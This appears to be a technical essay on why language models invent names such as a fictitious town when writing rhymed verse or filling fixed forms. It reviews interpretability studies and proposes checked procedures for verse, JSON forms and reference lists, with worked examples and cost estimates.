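More recent models behave similarly. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 4 12B declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 81% of questions about real but obscure ones. Steering it towards "unfamiliar" made it decline all the questions about well-known athletes, and steering it towards "familiar" made it decline none of the questions about obscure ones. But *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that only some models often decline when asked about obscure people, while others always supply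 a confident biography.

In all of these tests, the name was in the question, whereas the model itself wrote "Polreese" in the last line of its answer. The unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 responded to "Anthon" in the middle of a sentence, so a similar feature might well respond to "Polreese". But because it responds at the end of a name, it could not have prevented the model from writing this one. It could only influence what the model writes next, such as a correction or a note to the reader.

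### Factual representations that change with context

Another possibility is that verse changes what a model treats as true, so that the model no longer recognises an invented town as false. Research on conversations makes this worth considering, but doesn't make it more likely than the other explanations.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activity as it processed each possible answer. They trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones, then measured

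margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

added up over a set of questions. A positive margin means that the activity sorts the answers correctly, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers, the margin reversed and the classifier scored false answers as true. It might have been detecting the expected answer instead of the true one, so the researchers added opposite-day examples and retrained it.

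The improved classifier still reversed during role-play. In one scripted conversation, the model's character made increasingly strange claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Afterwards, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions had fallen only from 99% to 95%. In another script, two characters argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

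Openly fictional stories had much less effect than the role-play. The margin for related questions barely moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma became conscious.

This counts against the simple explanation that a request for verse switches the model into fiction, where it treats Polreese as real. A limerick for a staff page is a single short request with no long role-play before it. The evidence isn't decisive, because the researchers asked their questions after the story was finished and did not measure the model's activity while it was writing. They also did not show that the activity they measured causes the answers.

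A truth classifier trained on plain statements may measure something else in a poem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a classifier that ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time for ordinary statements in a chat with Llama 3.3 70B. According to the paper, however, such classifiers may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. "She grew up in the old fishing port of Polreese" is coherent and sounds likely, so it could score well even if the model doesn't represent it as true.

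### A hypothesis about Polreese

No study appears to have traced an invented proper noun in verse through a model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Haiku plans rhymes and how it recognises names, but they used separate prompts for each, and the paper that Haiku wrongly credited to Karpathy was real. Research on the neurons linked to false references covered only prose, and the researchers who collected Greek words invented by models did not examine the models' internal activity.

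Combining the findings gives the following hypothesis, which nobody has tested as a whole:

1. **The name comes early.** Before the last line begins, the sound of "Denise" and "peace" activates possible endings, and one of them is an invented place name or the beginnings of one.
2. **The line supplies a history.** The model writes "In the old fishing port of" because those words lead naturally to a place name, just as "like a starving" led to "rabbit". The invented town acquires an age, a trade and a coast.
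3. **The name check stays quiet.** A request for verse does not activate the "can't answer" features strongly enough to make the model stop, leave the hometown out or admit that it doesn't know.

The evidence for the first step is good for the sound but much weaker for the name. "Rabbit" is a common word with features of its own, while "Polreese" would probably take several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. A model could represent the sound "-eese" in the same way without having chosen a name, then assemble the rest of the word when it reaches that point in the text.

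In that case the first two steps would be swapped. The model might write "In the old fishing port of" because limericks often end with a place, and only then make up a name to fit the sound. This is at least as plausible as early planning, particularly for models that prepare only the last few words of a line. The finished limerick would look the same either way, so reading it can't show which came first.

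The third step depends on what the model has been told. If the request says that Denise grew up in Leicester, the model has no gap to admit, so there is no reason for the "can't answer" features to be active in prose or in verse. The rhyme alone could cause the invention. The name check matters more when the notes omit her hometown. A model that would admit the gap in a prose profile might still write Polreese in a limerick, perhaps because the "can't answer" signal is weaker there.

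A request for verse could plausibly weaken that signal. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, yet Haiku readily writes poems, so something must suppress or outweigh them when it does. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace the cause. It might be a general response to creative requests, which would leave the model just as free to invent a town in unrhymed verse.

### What would refute the hypothesis

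Each step makes a prediction that researchers could test by steering or by recording features:

| Test | Result that would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Inject "Leicester" as the planned end word before the last line | The line still ends with an invented port |
| Replace the rhyme sound before the last line | The model still writes "In the old fishing port of" and changes only the name |
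| Leave the hometown out of the notes, then record the "can't answer" features for a prose profile and a limerick | They are equally active in both, but the model invents a town only in the limerick |
| Strengthen the "can't answer" features while the model writes the limerick | It invents towns just as often |

The first test works because an injected word need not rhyme. If the early choice controls the line, the model should write something like "In the old Roman city of Leicester", just as Haiku wrote about a bot that was helpful and green. The second test would show whether the model planned the line early or made up the name at the last moment. If only the name changed, the first two steps would be wrong, although the rhyme would still have caused the model to invent the name.

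A negative result in the last test would be harder to interpret. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, even though other evidence suggested that these features contribute to declining. Researchers would need to show that their edit makes the model write that the hometown is missing when it answers in prose before they try the edit on verse.

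Researchers could also test whether a model's internal activity reflects that a name is invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag invented names, dates and citations token by token as a model writes, and tests them on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In long prose answers, the probes did far better than methods based on uncertainty. If such a probe flagged "Polreese" as strongly in a limerick as in a paragraph, the model would have the relevant information in both cases, and the difference would be in whether that information affected its output. Researchers would first have to check the probe on real but obscure place names in verse, since it might flag any unusual word at the end of a line.

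Gemma 3 27B would be a sensible model to start with because it has the clearest line-break plan of any open model tested so far. Researchers would still have to find its features for unfamiliar names and missing answers. They would also have to trace many limericks, because one successful trace would show that the mechanism can occur, but not how many invented names it accounts for.

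## Reducing invented names in constrained text

A rhyme or formatting rule does the most harm when no true answer fits it. The first remedies therefore change the request so that a true answer fits, and the later ones check the result. Starting with the checks would waste effort, because rejecting an invented name such as "Polreese" doesn't help if the true name, "Leicester", still has to rhyme with "peace".

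### Procedure for verse

1. Write the facts down in prose and list every name the verse may use, with its pronunciation.
2. Choose a rhyme sound that the true names allow, or keep those names away from the ends of lines.
3. State in the request that near-rhymes are acceptable.
4. Have the model write with placeholders such as [PERSON] and [TOWN], then fill them from the list.
5. Extract every proper noun from the finished text and compare it with the list. Check that the required names are there, then check each claim against the facts.
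6. Check the rhyme with a program or by reading the verse aloud.
7. If a draft fails, ask for another, up to a fixed limit. After that, use prose.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on verse about real people. The first two steps rest on the probability argument that the rule no longer excludes the true name if that name rhymes. A small change is often enough. For example, Denise's original limerick could have ended "And it's Leicester we thank for Denise", with the town inside the line and her name at the end.

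Allowing near-rhyme gives the model more words that fit both the rhyme and the facts. A tribute to someone from Glasgow, for example, could pair the city with "fiasco". No study has tested whether this reduces invention. The Greek study included only a few requests for imperfect rhyme, and those required it rather than allowing it.

*Chandomitra* (Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence for loosening the form. It tested models on turning English prose into Sanskrit verse with 32 syllables and fixed positions for some long and short ones. A small translation model with the metre enforced produced metrically correct verses 99.86% of the time. Two larger models, trained on such verse but free to break the metre, managed 57.4% and 52.5%. But human judges rated verses from one of the larger models as better poetry and closer to the English, while the enforced verses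 had breaks in their grammar. The models also differed in size and type, however, and the study did not count invented names.

When placeholders stand in for names, the model doesn't choose any names while rhyming. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, tested placeholders on customer service replies. Their software replaced the names, products and order numbers in 600 complaints with placeholders. Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters then wrote one sympathetic and one formal reply to each complaint, and the software put the original values back into the replies.

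None of the 1,200 replies contained a stray placeholder, but this is weak evidence about the models because the software deletes any placeholder it cannot fill. On average, replies contained only 1.2% to 3.7% of the recorded values, depending on the model. With about 7.5 values per complaint, even the best model restored only about one value in every four replies. A perfect score was not realistic, because some of the values were labels for mood and urgency. A current model would probably keep more placeholders, but a tribute that avoids false names by omitting the true ones is not much use, so step 5 includes a check for missing names.

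The list matters as much as the placeholders. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when the models they tested generated the names for the placeholders themselves, 39% of the characters in the English stories had names on the official list, compared with 52% when the models wrote normally.

Another of their strategies comes closest to testing step 5. A reviewer model extracted the names from each story, looked them up in a running tally, and sent the story back if a name had appeared too often, for up to three rounds. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 1%. But in German, the share of characters with listed names also fell, from 43% to 21%. The reviewer checked names only for repetition, so an invented name could pass as easily as a real one.

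For step 6, using a dedicated program is safer than asking the model whether its own lines rhyme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, language models sometimes applied a familiar rhyme pattern to a poem that had a different one. In one case, the model treated a ballad as a series of couplets, although only the second and fourth lines of each verse rhymed, so it reported pairs of words that do not rhyme.

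### Why a checker must test names as well as rhyme

The rhyme checker in the Greek study could pass invented words because it tested only sound and stress. Suppose that 30% of a model's drafts rhyme correctly and that half of those contain only real names. A checker that tests only rhyme would also pass the other half, which contain invented names.

A loop that checks only the rhyme accepts the first draft that rhymes, even if it contains an invented name, as half of the accepted poems do. Raising the limit on attempts doesn't help, because the loop stops once it accepts a draft.

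A double check accepts a draft only if it rhymes and all its names are real. The chance of that is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 per draft. If the drafts are independent, the loop needs 1/0.15, or about 6.7, drafts on average. The chance that at least one of 15 drafts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁵ ≈ 0.91

| | Rhyme check only | Rhyme and name check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 30% | 15% |
| Average number of drafts needed | 3.3 | 6.7 |
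| Success within 15 drafts | 99.5% | 91% |
| Accepted poems with an invented name | 50% | 0% |

The double check still fails for about one request in eleven, so the software needs a fallback. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina's program returns the last draft with a warning when it runs out of attempts. For a staff page, a plain sentence about Denise would be safer.

Real drafts are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that each draft has a 25% chance of passing for half of the requests and a 5% chance for the other half. The average is still 15%, but only about 76% of requests succeed within 15 drafts. Among the harder half, 54% succeed, and a different rhyme sound would probably help those requests more than further attempts. Telling the model which name failed might make the next draft more likely to pass, or might just lead the model to invent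 another name.

The name check will also make mistakes. If it misses the invented name in one out of ten drafts that contain one, the loop accepts 16.5% of drafts, and about 9% of the accepted poems contain an invented name, which is still far better than 50%.

For a text about a particular person, checking that each name is real is also not enough. Nice is a real place, so a check against a gazetteer would accept it. Comparing each name with the list of permitted names catches both Nice and Polreese.

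### A limerick for Denise, from fact list to checked text

In this constructed example, the personnel department still wants a limerick for the staff page. No model wrote the lines below.

The fact list has three entries: Denise audits the accounts, she is patient, and she grew up in Leicester. The permitted names are "Denise" and "Leicester", and both must appear. The list gives the pronunciation of Leicester as "Lester", because a model or program that relied on the spelling might look for the wrong rhymes.

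"Lester" rhymes with "pester", "tester" and "jester", so the town can end a line. The request explains that [TOWN] has two syllables and rhymes with "pester", since the placeholder itself has no useful sound. The first four lines come back like this:

> [PERSON] spent her childhood in [TOWN].  
> She's patient, however we pester.  
> She audits accounts  
> And checks the amounts,

The last line takes four attempts:

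| Last line | Rhyme | Names | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that she learned from Miss Prester. | Pass | Fail: "Prester" is not on the list | Fail |
| As she did for a small firm in Chester. | Pass | Fail: "Chester" is not on the list | Fail |
| For ten years no deadline has stressed her. | Pass | Pass | Fail: the list gives no length of service |
| So here's to our ledgers' best tester! | Pass | Pass | Pass |

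Miss Prester would have passed a check of the rhyme alone. Adding a gazetteer would not have caught the second line, because Chester is a real city. The third line has no proper noun, so only the comparison with the facts catches it. The fourth line contains a compliment, and readers of a tribute will recognize it as one.

After the program fills in the names, the limerick reads:

> Denise spent her childhood in Leicester.  
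> She's patient, however we pester.  
> She audits accounts  
> And checks the amounts,  
> So here's to our ledgers' best tester!

Both required names are there, and the factual claims match the list.

### Procedure for forms

A form also needs room for a true answer and a check on the content. Singh and colleagues found that all 21 models they tested returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Every model must therefore have put some wrong values into valid JSON.

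1. Add an escape value, such as "not stated", to every required field with a fixed list.
2. Let other fields be null, and remove minimum lengths from lists.
3. Add a text field where the model can give its reason for leaving an answer blank.
4. Accept a refusal in a fixed, machine-readable layout when the model can't complete the form.
5. Test each model on documents that lack the answer and on documents that contain it.

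For a staff note that doesn't mention where Denise was born, a completed form could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Denise",
  "birthplace_reason": "No birthplace in the note",
  "birthplace": null
}
```

If the document were blank or belonged to somebody else, the model could refuse the whole form:

```
{
  "status": "insufficient_data",
  "reason": "The document is not a staff note"
}
```

Usman tested the first two steps together. They worked for GPT-5.5 and nearly always for Claude Opus 4.8, but rarely for small open models, which is the reason for step 5. The documents that contain the answer matter too, because without them a model that always enters "not stated" would get a perfect score.

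He did not test a separate field for reasons. The idea is plausible because GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" when it had a text field where it could. Putting the reason before the value may also help, since the model writes the fields in order and would note the gap before it had to fill in the value. But the model also generates the reason, so it could invent a birthplace and then a source for it.

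The machine-readable refusal comes from Opus, which produced its own version when given support tickets without transcripts. Usman proposes that developers train models to respond this way. Nobody seems to have tested whether describing the refusal layout in advance makes other models use it. If the software enforces the format, the schema must allow the refusal layout as well as the usual one, or the decoder will block the refusal.

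Usman also suggests a linter, a program that scans a schema and flags every required fixed-list field without an escape value. This would be useful and take little effort. He writes that it would have caught every case in which a model invented answers 100% of the time, but several small models did so even on forms with escape values, which a linter would not have flagged.

### Procedure for references

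1. Ask for "up to ten" references, and say that a shorter list is acceptable.
2. Look up each reference in a public index.
3. Compare the title, the full author list, the journal or conference, and the year with the record.
4. Copy the details from the record instead of having the model retype them.
5. Search again by hand for anything the index does not contain, and remove it if that search fails too.

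The first step is reasonable but untested. For the lookup, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two designs that use a tool to retrieve records from publishers and indexes. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote a reference using web search. A program then fetched the record and checked that the titles roughly matched, and the model corrected its reference field by field. In the single-stage design, the model called the lookup tool itself while searching.

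| | Before lookup | After lookup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single-stage: references entirely correct | 46.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single-stage: references entirely correct | 53.0% | 70.4% |
| Three models, two-stage: references entirely correct | 50.9% | 78.3% |

The two-stage design also introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage design. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to separating searching from revising, but another difference may matter as much. In their published procedure, the two-stage program appears to take the paper's web address or identifier from the test set's records, while the single-stage model had to find it. Someone checking a chatbot's reference list would not have such records and would have to work from what the chatbot wrote.

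All 931 papers in the test existed, so the results show how well a lookup corrects details but don't measure whether it detects invented papers. When the year was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong 87% of the time, often because the model had described a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that author, venue and year are enough to detect such a mix-up.

Step 3 requires the full author list because checking only the first author misses many errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, the share of author fields counted as correct fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Some of that drop came from differences in how databases write names, but a third of the newly failed entries omitted co-authors.

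### Costs of the remedies

**Duller verse.** "And checks the amounts" is less fun than an old fishing port. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, measured a similar trade-off by training copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards:

| Reward during training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.34% | 16.95% |
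| Accuracy only | 0.72% | 9.74% |
| Writing quality only | 24.31% | 43.35% |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83% |
| Writing quality counts only if nothing is unsupported | 1.08% | 27.54% |

Training for accuracy alone made the writing worse, and training for style alone more than tripled the rate of unsupported content. The last row resembles the double check, because the model gets no reward for good writing unless the text first passes the accuracy check. That model improved on both measures, but the accuracy check was not the only cause. Yu and colleagues also moved gradually from creative tasks to factual ones during training, and when the tasks were in random order, the rate of unsupported content was 4.09%. They ran each experiment once, and the model that supplied the accuracy reward also judged the summaries, so any inventions it tended to miss would not have been counted.

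Other results suggest that accuracy need not make writing dull. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) found that the effect of reducing hallucination on divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied ideas, depends on the method. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' study, none of the naming strategies changed the variety of words in the stories much. Nobody needs the facts in a leaving card, so the department can skip the procedure there and keep Polreese.

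A program that expects text in the birthplace field may crash when it receives null, and one that expects a completed form may crash on a refusal. Developers have to update those programs before changing the schema. Providers' schema enforcement also rejects some long forms. For those forms, checking the answer afterwards may work better than enforcement. Ferguson and colleagues note that a model working from the prompt alone can skip a difficult field or enter null and still get the rest of the form right.

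In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' tests, writing with placeholders and naming the characters afterwards used 2.99 times as many tokens as writing normally. The reviewer needed an average of 2.65 calls per story, and its token use ranged from 470 to 16,885. A program could fill the placeholders from a fixed list, which would save the second call. Seven drafts of a limerick cost very little, but the difference between 3.3 and 6.7 drafts would matter to a company that produces thousands of personalised verses a day.

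**Real names missing from registers.** Every paper in Rao and Callison-Burch's test existed, but 11.1% of the lookups found nothing. The figure was 18.2% for papers on AI and 14.7% for recent papers, partly because indexes take time to add new work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 references are invented, and that a single lookup fails for all of those and for 11.1% of the real ones. An editor who treated every failed lookup as proof of invention would delete about 100 real references along with the 100 invented ones.

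Searching more than once helps a lot. In the same test, every lookup failed for only 2.1% of the references. At that rate the editor would lose about 19 real papers instead of 100, although a successful lookup can still return the wrong paper.

Registers of people and places have similar gaps. A gazetteer may omit a hamlet where somebody grew up. The department's own fact list is a better standard for a tribute, because it can include a rare surname or a tiny village. The list also has to be right, because if someone typed "Leister" into the staff record, the checker would reject the correct spelling and accept the misspelling.
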